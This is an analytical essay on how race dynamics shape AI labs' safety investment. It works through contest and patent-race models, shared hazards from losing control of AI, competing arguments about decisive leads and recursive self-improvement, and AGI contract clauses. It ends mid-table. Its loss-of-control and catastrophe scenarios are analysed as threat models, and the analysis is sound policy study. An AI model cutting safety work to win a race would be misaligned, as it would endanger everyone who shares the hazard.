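# Safety investment in technology races when the prize and the finish line are unclear

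## How economists model a race for a new technology

In a technology race, firms spend money to be first with a discovery or product, and the winner takes most of the reward. Economists have modelled such races since the 1970s, mostly with patents in mind, as when several companies are trying to make a drug that only one will own. In these models, firms can spend more on research than is best for them as a group, and where moving faster reduces safety, they can take more risk than they would choose together. Most of the models assume a prize of known size and a clear finish line, meaning an achievement that ends the race and determines who gets the prize. The companies now building advanced AI have neither. Several aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means AI that matches people across most intellectual work, though definitions differ. Nobody can say with confidence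 what the first company to build it would win, or how much a company arriving six months later would lose. This raises the question of whether uncertainty about the prize and the finish line makes AI labs more careful or less.

The answer depends on what the lab doesn't know. To explain why, we start with a race in which the firms know nearly everything.

### A contest for a fixed prize

The simplest model comes from Gordon Tullock, an economist who studied the money that firms spend on lobbying. In his model, n firms compete for a prize worth V, and each pays for its effort whether or not it wins. Economists call this a contest, and the rule that turns everyone's efforts into chances of winning is called a contest success function. Under Tullock's rule, a firm's chance of winning equals its share of the total effort, just as someone who buys 30 of the 100 tickets sold in a raffle has a 30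 percent chance of winning.

How much will a firm spend? Write x for its own effort and X for everybody's. Its expected profit is Vx/X − x. One more unit of effort costs 1 and raises its chance of winning by (X − x)/X², which shrinks as the firm's own share grows, because each new ticket also dilutes the tickets the firm already holds. The firm keeps adding effort until the gain just covers the cost:

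V(X − x)/X² = 1

If the firms are identical, X is n times x, and a line of algebra gives

x = (n − 1)V/n²

*Optimal sequential contests* (Hinnosaar, 2018) gives this solution for a prize of 1 and notes that the equilibrium is unique. An equilibrium is a set of choices in which no firm would gain by changing only its own.

If the prize is worth 100, two firms spend 25 each, for a total of 50. Five firms spend only 16 each, but the total rises to 80. In general, n firms together spend a fraction (n − 1)/n of the prize's value. Expected profit per firm falls from 25 with two firms to 4 with five. The spending creates nothing in this model, since the prize is worth 100 however much the firms spend. If all five firms cut their effort to a tenth, each would still have a one in five chance of winning, and all would be better off. But a firm that cut back alone would lose most of its chance of winning.

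### A race for a patent

Lobbying isn't research, of course. Research money does something useful even when it is excessive, because it brings the discovery nearer. Loury (1979), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, built that into the model. A firm that spends x at the outset buys a hazard rate h(x), which is the probability per unit of time that it makes the discovery, given that it has not made it yet. With a hazard rate of 0.1 a year the firm has roughly a 10 percent chance in any year it is still searching, and an average wait of ten years. The first firm to succeed takes V and the rest get nothing. (Loury's own prize is a perpetual stream of income; V here stands for the value of that stream on the day of the discovery.)

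A firm's chance of eventually winning is then its own hazard rate divided by the sum of all firms' hazard rates. This is Tullock's rule with hazard rates in place of efforts, and *Tournaments with a Standard* (Drugov, Ryvkin and Zhang, 2024) uses the similarity to carry results from one model to the other. Loury's model also gives the expected time to discovery. If two firms each have a hazard rate of 0.1 per year, the discovery takes five years on average, compared with ten for one firm alone.

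Let r be the interest rate and H the combined hazard rate of a firm's rivals. The value today of the firm's shot at the prize is Vh/(r + H + h). It falls short of V because a rival may get there first, which is what H stands for, and because money that comes later is worth less, which is what r stands for. If h′ is the amount by which one more unit of spending raises the firm's hazard rate, the firm stops spending when

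Vh′(r + H)/(r + H + h)² = 1

Imagine next a planner who runs all n firms and cares only about their total profit. It makes no difference to the planner which of them wins. The total is Vnh/(r + nh) − nx, and the planner stops when

Vh′r/(r + nh)² = 1

With identical firms H equals (n − 1)h, so the two denominators are the same. The private return to one more unit of effort therefore exceeds the social return by the factor

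(r + (n − 1)h)/r

With two firms, an interest rate of 0.05 and a hazard rate of 0.1, the factor is 0.15/0.05, or 3. At the same level of spending, the last unit of research is worth three times as much to the firm that pays for it as to the two firms together.

The r in the numerator is the real gain from having the discovery sooner. The extra comes from (n − 1)h, the rate at which rivals would have made the same discovery. To that extent, the firm only takes a prize that another firm would have won. With five firms the factor is 9. It grows without limit as the interest rate falls towards zero, because a very patient planner sees hardly any point in hurrying, while each firm still wants to be first.

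This is the classic case for overinvestment, research spending above the level that would maximise the total gain of all concerned. How far firms overspend depends on how quickly the returns to extra spending diminish, so a factor of 3 does not mean that they spend three times too much. But in Loury's model, two or more competing firms spend too much when their number is fixed, and too many firms join when entry is free. The result does not depend on Loury's particular hazard rates. *Distributional Competition* (Whitmeyer, 2026) lets firms choose any probability distribution over discovery dates, at a cost, and breakthroughs still come earlier than the planner would choose. The reason is the same in both models, that each firm values the whole prize, whereas the planner values only the earlier discovery.

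Lee and Wilde (1980), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, reworked Loury's model so that firms pay for research continuously until one of them succeeds. With that one change, an extra rival makes each firm spend more, whereas Loury had found that it makes each firm spend less. Dasgupta and Stiglitz (1980), in *Uncertainty, Industrial Structure, and the Speed of R&D*, also considered the number of laboratories and the riskiness of the research. They found that a market may do research too fast while choosing projects that are too safe.

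### Who gets the value of the discovery

The factor of 3 assumes that the winner's prize equals the discovery's value to society. The two usually differ. For example, customers get more from a new drug than they pay for it, and other laboratories learn from it.

Suppose the winner captures only a share s of the social value. The private return shrinks in proportion, and the factor becomes s(r + (n − 1)h)/r, or 3s with the numbers above. A firm that captures half the value still has 1.5 times the proper incentive, while one that captures a quarter has 0.75 times and spends too little. The break-even share is a third. Whether firms in real industries capture more or less than that is an empirical question. *Rent Dissipation in R&D Races* (Doraszelski, 2008) cites a 1977 study of 17 industrial innovations with a median rate of return of 56 percent to society and 25 percent to the innovating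 firm. These rates can't be used directly as values of s, but the gap between them is a reason not to assume that firms overinvest.

The loser's payoff matters just as much. *The Timing of Innovation* (Reinganum, 1989), a survey of these models, describes a family of them in which the first to invent takes everything. Doraszelski dropped that assumption and worked through two extreme cases with two firms. In one, the winner receives 0.23 and the loser zero, and each firm's research effort is 0.167, about twice the 0.085 that would be best for the pair. In the other, the loser can copy the discovery at once and for free, so both receive 0.23. Each firm's effort drops to 0.073, little more than half of the 0.129 that would be best for the pair. The race has become a waiting game in which each firm hopes the other will do the work, even though the discovery is worth as much to the winner as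 before.

For predicting how hard anyone will race, the prize is the difference between what a racer gets by winning and what it gets by losing. In Doraszelski's copying case, that difference is zero. An AI company could face an enormous market and still have a small prize in this sense if the runner-up got nearly as much business.

Other models differ on whether competing firms do too much research or too little. *Rivalry and the Excessive Allocation of Resources to Research* describes a model in which firms may overspend even though they cannot capture the full value of what they find. Sah and Stiglitz, in *The Invariance of R+D to the Number of Firms in the Industry*, present one in which the market does less research than society would want. Races waste money when winning pays far better than losing and the winner keeps a good part of the value, but not in every case.

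### When speed costs safety

In all of these models, the only thing a firm can overspend is money. An AI lab can also go faster by skipping pre-release tests, security work, and research into keeping its systems under control. Because safety work slows the lab down, anything that makes speed valuable to the lab is a reason to do less safety work. This includes the part of that value that comes only from taking the prize from a rival. How bad this is depends on who suffers when something goes wrong.

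A rocket company that skips its tests and blows up its own launch pad has taken a private risk, because it bears the loss itself and its rival may even gain. Game experiments on AI races have used risks of this kind. In the game behind *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), a study of frontier language models in an idealised AI race, two companies choose in each round between a safe step, which costs money and moves them forward by 1, and an unsafe step, which moves them forward by 1.5. The race stops after a number of rounds that the players don't know. The leader then wins the prize unless it fails a random draw, in which case it also loses all its earnings. Each unsafe step it took makes failure more likely. A company that finishes behind faces no draw. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), unsafe steps likewise endanger only a player who wins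 or ties. A player who is well behind therefore bears the risk of its unsafe steps only if it catches up.

A shared hazard is a risk of disaster that one firm's work creates and all firms bear, such as the risk of a lab losing control of a powerful AI system. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models labs that divide their computing power between serving customers, research that makes AI more capable, and safety research. A catastrophe at any one lab destroys every lab's stake. Going slower gives the labs more time to build up safety knowledge before they reach each level of capability, but it also keeps them at each dangerous level for longer. In Gan's baseline, if safety research produced no knowledge, delay would only prolong the labs' exposure to the hazard.

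Gan then asks how much waiting another month must reduce the hazard for a lab to agree to wait. For three labs acting as one, the threshold is 0.25 percent a month, which is the discount rate, because the only drawback of waiting is that the money comes later. For one of the three acting alone, the threshold triples to 0.75 percent because the lab bears only a third of the hazard that its speed adds. It rises by another 7.5 percentage points because a month's delay worsens the lab's odds of winning the prize. The total is about 8.3 percent, some 33 times the joint threshold. In Gan's illustration, the racing labs take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, compared with 69 months under a common rule.

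Gan set the strength of the contest so that racing labs would put half their computing power into research, so the 7.5 points follow from an assumed speed and can't be evidence for it. The more interesting result is how the two forces combine. In the baseline, racing carries a 75 percent probability of catastrophe, which is also a scenario figure rather than an estimate. If the contest is removed but each lab still bears only a third of its own hazard, the probability falls to 12 percent. If the contest remains but each lab counts all of its own hazard, it falls to 33 percent. Under a common rule, it is 6 percent. A lab that ignores two thirds of the danger it creates in effect gives every advantage of speed, including the advantage of beating its rivals, three times the weight.

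Even the common rule reflects only the labs' interests. Gan leaves out what customers would gain from earlier AI and what everybody else would lose in a catastrophe, so 69 months could be too slow or too fast for the public. The idea that the value of coming first can crowd out safety predates this model, and its best-known version is the AI race model of Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman.

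### Four things a lab may not know

People who call the AI race ambiguous may mean any of four different things.

The uncertainty may be about the size of the prize. In the basic models, this uncertainty alone doesn't change how much a firm spends if the firm cares only about its average winnings. Such a firm values a coin toss between 0 and 200 the same as a certain 100, and in a Tullock contest with two firms it spends 25 in both cases. Firms change their spending if the average prize changes or if they dislike gambling.

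The uncertainty in a race may be about where the finish line is, or whether there is one. Loury's firms face some of this uncertainty, since none of them knows when the discovery will come, but they do know what would count as the discovery and what their hazard rates are. Doraszelski (2003), in *An R&D race with knowledge accumulation*, objected that such races have no memory. A firm that has searched for ten years without success is in the same position as on its first day and has no reason to change its plans, whereas a real laboratory would have learned something by then, perhaps that there was nothing to find.

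The distance to the finish line also matters, and it can raise or lower effort. Drugov and colleagues added a minimum standard to the Tullock contest, so that nobody wins unless someone's performance is good enough. With two firms and a prize of 100, the most motivating standard raises each firm's effort from 25 to about 28. If the standard is high enough, however, the small chance of reaching it no longer justifies the cost, and the firms spend nothing. A race may also have no finish line, only income that goes to whoever is ahead at the time, and that requires a different kind of model.

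A third possible meaning is the danger threshold, the level of capability beyond which disaster becomes possible or certain. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that advance a technology while risking a disaster that would end both firms' income. The risk depends only on how far the leader has advanced, so it stops growing when the leader stops. This amounts to a threshold at an unknown level of capability. If the hazard rate is constant, a firm learns nothing about the danger of the next advance from having made the last one safely. If the rate rises, each advance is more dangerous than the one before.

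Finally, the uncertainty may be about how many rivals there are, how close they are, and whether they have slowed down. The basic models avoid this problem by assuming that all firms are identical. Yet what firms can see of each other affects how hard they work. Hinnosaar found that five players who move in turn, each seeing the total spent so far, put in more total effort than 24 who choose without seeing what the others spend, because the early players spend extra to discourage the later ones. Expecting stronger rivals can make a firm spend more or less. In Loury's race, the firm spends more if its own hazard rate is higher than its rivals' combined rate plus the interest rate, and less otherwise. In Doraszelski's 2003 paper, the firm that is behind eventually works harder than the leader, whereas in older models of races with several stages it tends to fall further behind.

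### Risk and ambiguity

Uncertainty about each of these unknowns can be either risk, where the probabilities are known, as with a fair die, or what decision theorists call ambiguity, where they are not.

Daniel Ellsberg illustrated the difference between known and unknown odds in 1961 with a thought experiment. One urn holds 50 red balls and 50 black balls. Another holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown mix. Many people prefer to draw from the first urn whether they are offered a reward for drawing red or the same reward for drawing black, because they want to avoid unknown odds. No single guess about the second urn's mix can explain both choices, since the urn would have to hold fewer than 50 red balls and fewer than 50 black ones.

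By this standard, the models above are about risk. Loury's firms don't know when they will succeed, but they know the probability of success in every year. Fudenberg and Koh's firms don't know where the threshold lies, but they know the hazard rate at each level of technology. That gives them the odds for where the threshold might be, which no AI lab has.

One way to model a decision-maker who dislikes ambiguity, or unknown odds, is to assume it judges each option by the worst probabilities it can't rule out. If two such firms enter a Tullock contest knowing only that the prize is between 40 and 160, each will act as if it were 40 and spend 10. Firms that assumed the midpoint, 100, would each spend 25. The same pessimism about the danger threshold would slow a lab down, since it would plan for the highest hazard it considers plausible. Pessimism about rivals can have the opposite effect,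 because the worst case is then a rival about to win, and in Lee and Wilde's version of the race, a firm that believes this spends more on getting there first.

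## Whether AI has a finish line and a lasting prize

In the models above, a lab is tempted to skip safety work because coming first is worth more than coming second. If AI development has no finish line, or if the winner's advantage soon fades, the difference may be small and rushing may be a mistake. But if the first lab to reach some level of AI could keep all others behind it permanently, the difference would be enormous.

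### The case against a finish line

Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, argue that AI competition has neither a finish line nor a lasting prize. They are American law professors writing about the rivalry between the United States and China, but most of their argument applies to companies too. They point out that AI has no clear endpoint like the planting of an American flag on the Moon, which ended the space race. Armies and companies will keep adding capabilities for as long as they compete, and a temporary lead brings only small rewards.

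The rewards are small partly because knowledge spreads to competitors. In 2017 Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and OpenAI, then a small lab, used it to overtake Google. Companies also copy each other by distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies of distilling its models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges.

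Secrecy doesn't necessarily preserve a leader's advantage. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first model built to reason at length before answering, and revealed little about how it worked. But rivals learned the most important fact for them, that the approach worked at scale, from the release itself. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, its own reasoning model. A leader in this position does the follower's exploring for it, so if the leader speeds up, the follower may keep pace.

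Arbel and Tokson also doubt that the first company to build a very capable model would keep its customers. A telephone network becomes more useful to each user as more people join, which makes it hard for a newcomer to compete. AI products show little of this network effect, and users can switch to whichever model is cheaper or more convenient. Arbel and Tokson are less sure about this point, and they grant that there are strong arguments on both sides about whether labs will find some other way to hold on to their market.

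The best counterexamples to the claim about leaks are stealth aircraft and extreme ultraviolet lithography, the process for printing the most advanced chips. Leaders in both fields have stayed ahead for decades. Arbel and Tokson reply that these leads depend on factories and on manufacturing skill that nobody can learn from a paper, whereas AI advances spread through publications, public access to the models and the hiring of researchers. That is a good answer for algorithms but a weaker one for computing power, which depends on the chips this lithography produces. Arbel and Tokson also accept that chips, data centres and electricity may be the way to a sustainable lead.

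### What the winner would do next

In *'Winning' AI Arms Races*, the essayist Gwern asks supporters of an AI race what the United States would do if it built AGI a year before China, and China, now knowing it was possible, declared a national emergency and set out to build its own. The United States could try to cripple Chinese AI projects by hacking, bomb them, or share the technology in return for peace. It could also do nothing and enjoy a year of rapid economic growth until the Chinese systems arrived. Gwern suspects that governments would avoid the drastic options and settle for an easier stopgap. When the United States was the only country with an atomic bomb, the mathematician John von Neumann favoured a nuclear strike on Moscow to keep it that way, but there was never any prospect of the government doing it.

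Arbel and Tokson similarly argue that the only lasting way to win a military race is to conquer the rival, destroy its ability to do AI research, or threaten it with annihilation. A permanent prize therefore depends on what the winner is prepared to do after coming first. If permanent dominance is worth 100, a year's head start is worth 5, and there is a 10 percent chance that the winner would do what dominance requires, the expected value of coming first is 14.5. Of that, 10 comes from an action that the winner will probably never take.

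The prize could even be negative. Katja Grace, who writes about AI risk, has compared AI development to a race between cities to pull wooden horses through their own gates. Each city wants to get its horse inside first, but nobody knows whether the horses contain treasure or soldiers. Other cities pulling hard is no reason to pull. Grace argues that people can be racing even when it is not in their interest, and that "we have to win the race" is then a poor excuse for endangering others or giving up on an agreement.

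The comparison works best if the soldiers sack only the city that let them in. A sensible city would then leave its horse outside, however fast the others were pulling theirs. But loss of control over AI is a shared hazard, as if several horses were entering different districts of the same city. Refusing one's own horse gives little protection against the neighbour's. Racing may then be the best response to a rival who races, even if both would prefer to stop.

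### The case for a decisive lead

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an influential version of the opposing case in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. His argument rests on recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps develop better AI, which then helps even more. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes how this could make progress explosive, particularly if AI systems could improve a wide range of their own capabilities without human help.

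Aschenbrenner expects the process to lead to superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human. He thinks a country that had it would have the equivalent of billions of scientists working day and night, and could make a century of military progress in less than a decade. He argues that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive as the American-led coalition's technological lead in the 1991 Gulf War. The coalition's weapons were 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's, and it destroyed more than 3,000 tanks while losing 31 of its own.

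The arithmetic works for the longer leads. A century of progress in a decade is ten times the normal pace, so a lead of two or three years would be worth 20 or 30. But a two-month lead would be worth less than two years, much less than the lead in the Gulf War. Aschenbrenner's stronger claim, that "mere months could be decisive", requires AI to go from roughly human level to well beyond it in a few months, which he thinks is plausible.

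In answer to Gwern, Aschenbrenner also argues that the winner should use its lead to impose safety rules on everybody else, as the United States did with nuclear technology when it offered help with peaceful uses in return for promises not to build weapons. Military power would back the winner's offer, and Aschenbrenner thinks that power could extend to finding and destroying a rival's nuclear forces. Arbel and Tokson doubt that, because many of China's nuclear systems are not networked and would be hard to disable by hacking.

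Aschenbrenner argues that a large lead gives a country time for safety work. A country two years ahead could stop for six months in the middle of the intelligence explosion to make sure its systems were under control, but one only two months ahead could not. He considers a treaty fanciful, because each side could gain too much by secretly breaking it. He therefore wants the leader to be further ahead, which requires much better security because he believes China could now easily steal the key algorithms. He agrees with his critics that knowledge leaks, but he thinks governments can stop it.

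Some people who want the United States to stay ahead expect a smaller prize. *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* contrasts Aschenbrenner's "decisive" advantage with the milder language of Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Amodei has written of "robust military superiority" and of sharing AI's benefits with countries that join a democratic coalition.

In *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), published under the heading "Winning the Race", the White House compared AI to the space race and called victory "imperative". But the prize it describes is less clear-cut than a Moon landing. According to the government's *AI Action Plan* website, whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain broad economic and security benefits. A lead in ecosystem size is a matter of degree, and a country can lose it from one year to the next.

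Officials have nonetheless drawn conclusions about safety from the idea of a race. Arbel and Tokson report that when Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the US military to build AI into its systems, he argued that moving too slowly was more dangerous than "imperfect alignment" between AI and its users.

### Does a lead grow or shrink?

The two sides disagree mainly about whether a lead compounds or decays, but "lead" can mean either how far behind the follower is in time or how much more the leader's system can do on a given day. The capability gap can widen while the time lag stays the same. If AI capability doubled every six months, a leader six months ahead would always be twice as capable as the follower. If it doubled every month, the same six-month lead would make the leader 64 times as capable.

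*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) applies the model of racing labs described earlier to two countries. Capability again runs from 0, automated machine-learning engineering, to 1, AI that outdoes human scientists. Because better AI speeds up research, the leader takes about 15 months to get halfway and only three more to finish. The follower starts six months behind, which at that stage is a capability gap of 0.06. Under Gan's equations, the leader is at about 0.29 six months before it finishes. If the follower stayed exactly six months behind, the gap when the leader reached 1 would therefore be about 0.71, roughly 12 times the initial gap.

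In the model, the follower also learns from the leader, which closes about 11 percent of the remaining gap each month in addition to the follower's own research. At the start, this borrowed knowledge accounts for 81 percent of the follower's progress. If the leader stops, the follower has less and less left to copy and needs 12 months to catch up. With as much computing power as the leader, it would need only 4.4 months. Gan calculated the 81 percent from the six-month lag and 12-month catch-up in a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, not from measurements.

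Whether leaks can keep up with self-improvement depends on how strong each is. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) uses separate numbers for how strongly improvements lead to more improvements within a lab and how much passes between labs. A much simpler version with two identical labs shows how the two interact. Suppose each improvement leads to 1.2 more at the same lab and 0.3 at its rival, and the leader has just made 10 improvements and the follower 8. In the next round, the leader makes 14.4 and the follower 12.6. Both are speeding up, but the gap between them has shrunk from 2 to 1.8.

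Now suppose the labs guard their secrets better, so that each improvement leads to 1.5 more at home and only 0.1 at the rival. The leader then makes 15.8 and the follower 13, and the gap grows to 2.8. The gap grows whenever the number at home exceeds the number leaked by more than 1. But the follower's rate has still risen from 80 to 82 percent of the leader's. A lead can therefore grow in absolute terms while it shrinks in relative terms, and which matters more depends on the prize. A customer choosing between two chatbots may not care about a small relative difference, while an army might care a lot about being first to have a particular weapon.

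Arbel and Tokson doubt that self-improvement can stay strong enough for long. Technologies usually run into diminishing returns, and in AI each further gain in performance has tended to need a multiple of the computing power used for the last one. They expect hardware and electricity to become the bottleneck, and rivals may be better placed to supply both. Aschenbrenner agrees at least about electricity, noting in 2024 that China had built roughly as much generating capacity in a decade as the United States had in total.

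The record so far favours the view that leads decay. But o1 and R1 came out when people still did most AI research, and the argument for a lasting lead is about what happens once AI does most of it. *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, an essay on the website Kritik Bakis, separates the question of whether progress leads to superintelligence or runs into limits from the question of how easy it is to catch up. A narrow lead could be decisive if superintelligence comes, but is much less likely to be if AI stays brilliant at some tasks and poor at others. Past quick catch-ups are some evidence of how easy it is to follow, but very little evidence of whether superintelligence is coming.

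### Is it a prisoner's dilemma?

Racing may be avoidable even if the prize is valuable. People who call it unavoidable often describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither defected. On this account, each side would like to slow down but would be worse off if it did.

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), of the American research organisation RAND, tested the idea with a simple model in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. Two countries each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated pace with less effort to reduce risk. Exactly one will build AGI first. The winner receives A and the loser receives B. If they choose the same pace, each has an even chance of winning. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance drops to x. If either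 accelerates, both lose c, which represents the danger of hurried development.

A country whose rival keeps to the baseline can raise its chance of winning from 0.5 to 1 − x by accelerating. The gain is worth (0.5 − x)(A − B), and the price is c. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

The prize, as defined earlier, is A − B. To see how its size changes the game, suppose the winner always receives 100, x is 0.25 and c is 10. The table shows what a country can expect if the loser receives 20, making the prize 80, and if the loser receives 80, making the prize 20.

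| The country's choice | Rival keeps to the baseline | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| Keep to the baseline | Prize of 80: **60**<br>Prize of 20: **90** | Prize of 80: **30**<br>Prize of 20: **75** |
| Accelerate | Prize of 80: **70**<br>Prize of 20: **85** | Prize of 80: **50**<br>Prize of 20: **80** |

With the large prize, accelerating is better in both columns, so both countries accelerate and get 50 each when they could have had 60. With the small prize, a country whose rival holds back should also hold back, since that yields 90 rather than 85. Holding back becomes the better response to a rival that holds back when the prize falls below 40. Winning is worth 100 in both cases, and only the loser's payoff differs.

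However, a small prize doesn't guarantee restraint, because if the rival accelerates, a country still does better by accelerating too (80 versus 75). Economists call this a coordination game, because each country wants to do whatever the other does, and they need some way to settle on the better outcome. The figures in the right-hand column depend heavily on the assumption that a second hurried project adds no danger to the first. If it added enough danger, a country would do better to hold back even if its rival accelerated.

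Abraham and colleagues also assume that AGI is a sudden break with earlier AI and that somebody is certain to build it, so their game has the clear finish line that Arbel and Tokson deny. A second version of the model makes the date uncertain. In each round there is a probability p that AGI doesn't arrive, and the countries earn income from ordinary AI while they wait. If each country sticks to one pace throughout, joint restraint is stable when

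((1 − p)/p) × ((0.5 − x)(A − B) − c) < C − F

Here C is a country's income per round when both countries hold back, and F is its income when it alone accelerates. With the large prize from the table, the second bracket is 10. If AGI has a 50 percent chance of arriving in each round, C must exceed F by more than 10 for restraint to last. If the chance is 10 percent, C must exceed F by more than about 1.1. A distant finish line therefore weakens the temptation to race for it, but C must still exceed F. This is hard to achieve because a company that moves faster than its rivals usually has better products to sell in the meantime. In models where such income never ends, it becomes the main reason to keep racing.

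An August 2026 post called *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* considers a starker choice, between building superintelligence and not building it. Winning is worth W and losing is equally bad. There is a probability q that the winner loses control of its AI, which costs everybody D. If nobody builds, nothing changes. A country that builds while its rival pauses can expect (1 − q)W − qD. That is less than nothing, and pausing is better, when

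q > W/(W + D)

If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, the game becomes a stag hunt once the probability of doom exceeds 10 percent. In a stag hunt, each side prefers to cooperate if it can rely on the other to do the same. The post is partly a reply to the commentator Hunter Ash, who had argued that an agreement could work only if the probability of doom was well above 50 percent. That would be right if doom were only as bad as winning is good. The post notes that Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the probability of doom at 10 percent or more.

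The threshold doesn't depend on how bad it would be to lose, because a country whose rival has paused isn't about to lose. An agreement to pause is therefore still possible when countries fear losing. But if a country has any doubt about its rival, then the worse losing would be, the surer it must be that the rival will pause. Suppose q is 20 percent and doom is nine times as bad as winning is good. A country should then pause if it is at least 44 percent sure that its rival will. If losing is three times as bad as winning is good, it needs to be 62 percent sure.

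One reader objected that decision-makers may not think the harm of doom far exceeds the benefit of victory. For example, someone who expects superintelligence to cure ageing has a personal reason to gamble on it. The closer the harm and benefit are in size, the closer the threshold is to 50 percent.

Despite their titles, the two models don't really contradict each other. Both contain a prisoner's dilemma and a coordination game, and in both a smaller gain from winning turns the dilemma into the coordination game. If Arbel and Tokson are right about the prize, an agreement to go slower is easier to reach than talk of a race suggests, but if Aschenbrenner is right, the outcome depends on how likely the leaders think a catastrophe is.

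### Contracts that depended on AGI

AGI is the most obvious candidate for a finish line, but there is no agreed definition of it. Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* reports a range of definitions. ChatGPT already counted as "emerging AGI" on a scale that Google DeepMind researchers proposed in 2023. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in 2024 that he no longer thought of AGI as a moment in time, although his company had a contract with Microsoft that treated it as one.

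*Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces the clause's wording from the start. In 2019 OpenAI announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner. Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology were to end once OpenAI achieved AGI. OpenAI publicly defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which leaves open how to measure the work and how much of it counts as most.

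In December 2024, the news site The Information reported a more concrete test from a 2023 agreement. OpenAI would have achieved AGI when it had systems able to generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. An accountant can check past profits, but whether a system is able to generate that much is still a matter of opinion. The test also has little to do with intelligence, since a brilliant system might fail it if competition kept its price low.

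In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI (OpenAI, 2025). The announcement did not include a test for the panel to apply. Once the panel verified AGI, OpenAI would stop paying Microsoft a share of its revenue. If this happened before 2030, Microsoft would also lose its rights to confidential research methods. Microsoft's exclusive rights lasted only until AGI, although it would keep a licence to models and products through 2032, including any built after AGI. OpenAI therefore stood to gain from an early declaration and Microsoft from a late one.

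The arrangement lasted six months. In April 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that its payments would continue through 2030, up to a cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft's licence still ran through 2032 but was no longer exclusive. The announcement did not mention AGI, but Willison took the new wording to mean that the clause no longer applied. *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft*, a news report that puts the revenue share at 20 percent, interprets it similarly. The contract itself had made reaching AGI worth money to OpenAI, and the companies replaced that part of the prize with dates and a cap.

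Amazon's investment in OpenAI may have contained a similar condition, but nobody outside the deal can confirm it. In February 2026, Reuters' *Amazon's $50 billion OpenAI investment may depend on IPO or AGI* (2026) relayed a report from The Information that $35 billion would depend on OpenAI either going public or reaching an AGI milestone, though the terms were still under negotiation. GeekWire's *How Amazon's $50B OpenAI deal actually works* explains that the final agreement named a public offering as one event that would oblige Amazon to pay, and that the other event was redacted in the public filing. Altman said at the time that OpenAI was making no new deals "that stop when AGI gets reached", but that doesn't strictly rule out a payment triggered by AGI. According to Shopifreaks' *Amazon finishes paying out its $50B OpenAI investment* (2026), Amazon had paid in full by early August without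 a public offering. This doesn't prove that the redacted event occurred, since Amazon was free to pay early.

The most important rule of this kind for safety was a promise in OpenAI's 2018 Charter. OpenAI worried that the last stage of AGI development could become a race without time for precautions, so it said that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the project succeeding within two years. A lab that expects to join the winner has less to lose by coming second, so a credible promise of this sort would make the prize smaller just when the race was closest.

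But the trigger is a forecast about an event that OpenAI had defined only loosely, and the Charter doesn't say who would make the forecast or judge whether a rival was safety-conscious. It promises to settle such details case by case. In April 2026, Altman (2026) published a new list of commitments, *Our principles*, that didn't include this one. He wrote instead that OpenAI expected periods in which it would need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. Euronews (2026) reported that OpenAI would no longer step aside for a safer project, but the Charter was still on OpenAI's website in June and still included the promise.

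## The view that a large expected prize drives out safety

Nobody knows whether the first company to build AGI would win anything lasting, and the question may stay open until somebody builds it. On one view, this doubt does not improve safety, because a lab that sees even a small chance of permanent dominance from coming first has reason to race if dominance is valuable enough.

The argument assumes that the racers are risk-neutral (they care only about their average winnings), that they hold the same beliefs about the prize, and that they learn nothing more about it before the race ends. The last assumption rules out one reason to wait, which is to learn more about the prize. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that a first-mover advantage can make firms deploy AI too early, but that firms may also hold back to let their rivals do the risky experimenting.

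Under these assumptions, the Tullock contest is enough to prove the point. A firm that contributes x of the total effort X can expect Vx/X − x. Suppose nobody knows V. The firm's chance of winning depends only on the efforts, and nobody can adjust those to a number they don't know, so the firm simply multiplies its chance of winning by the average prize, E(V). The same algebra as before then gives

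x = (n − 1)E(V)/n²

Two firms therefore spend 25 each for a 1 percent chance of a prize of 10,000, just as they would for a guaranteed prize of 100. If there is a 99 percent chance that AI is an ordinary business with a prize of 20 and a 1 percent chance that the prize is 10,000, the average prize is about 120. Each firm then spends about 30, although the prize is almost certainly 20, for which each would spend only 5.

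### The gap between winner and loser

Firms in that contest spend money to compete, but a lab that skips safety work accepts a higher risk of disaster, and this changes what counts as a large prize. In a simple example, two labs each have a 50 percent chance of winning. One of them could skip a test, which would raise its chance to 70 percent but add a 10 percent risk of a disaster that wipes out both labs' payoffs. The table shows that lab's expected payoff in five cases. In the last two, a disaster would also make the lab lose 100 that it had before the race.

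| Winner gets | Loser gets | Other loss in a disaster | Keep the test | Skip the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 80 | 0 | **90** | 85 |
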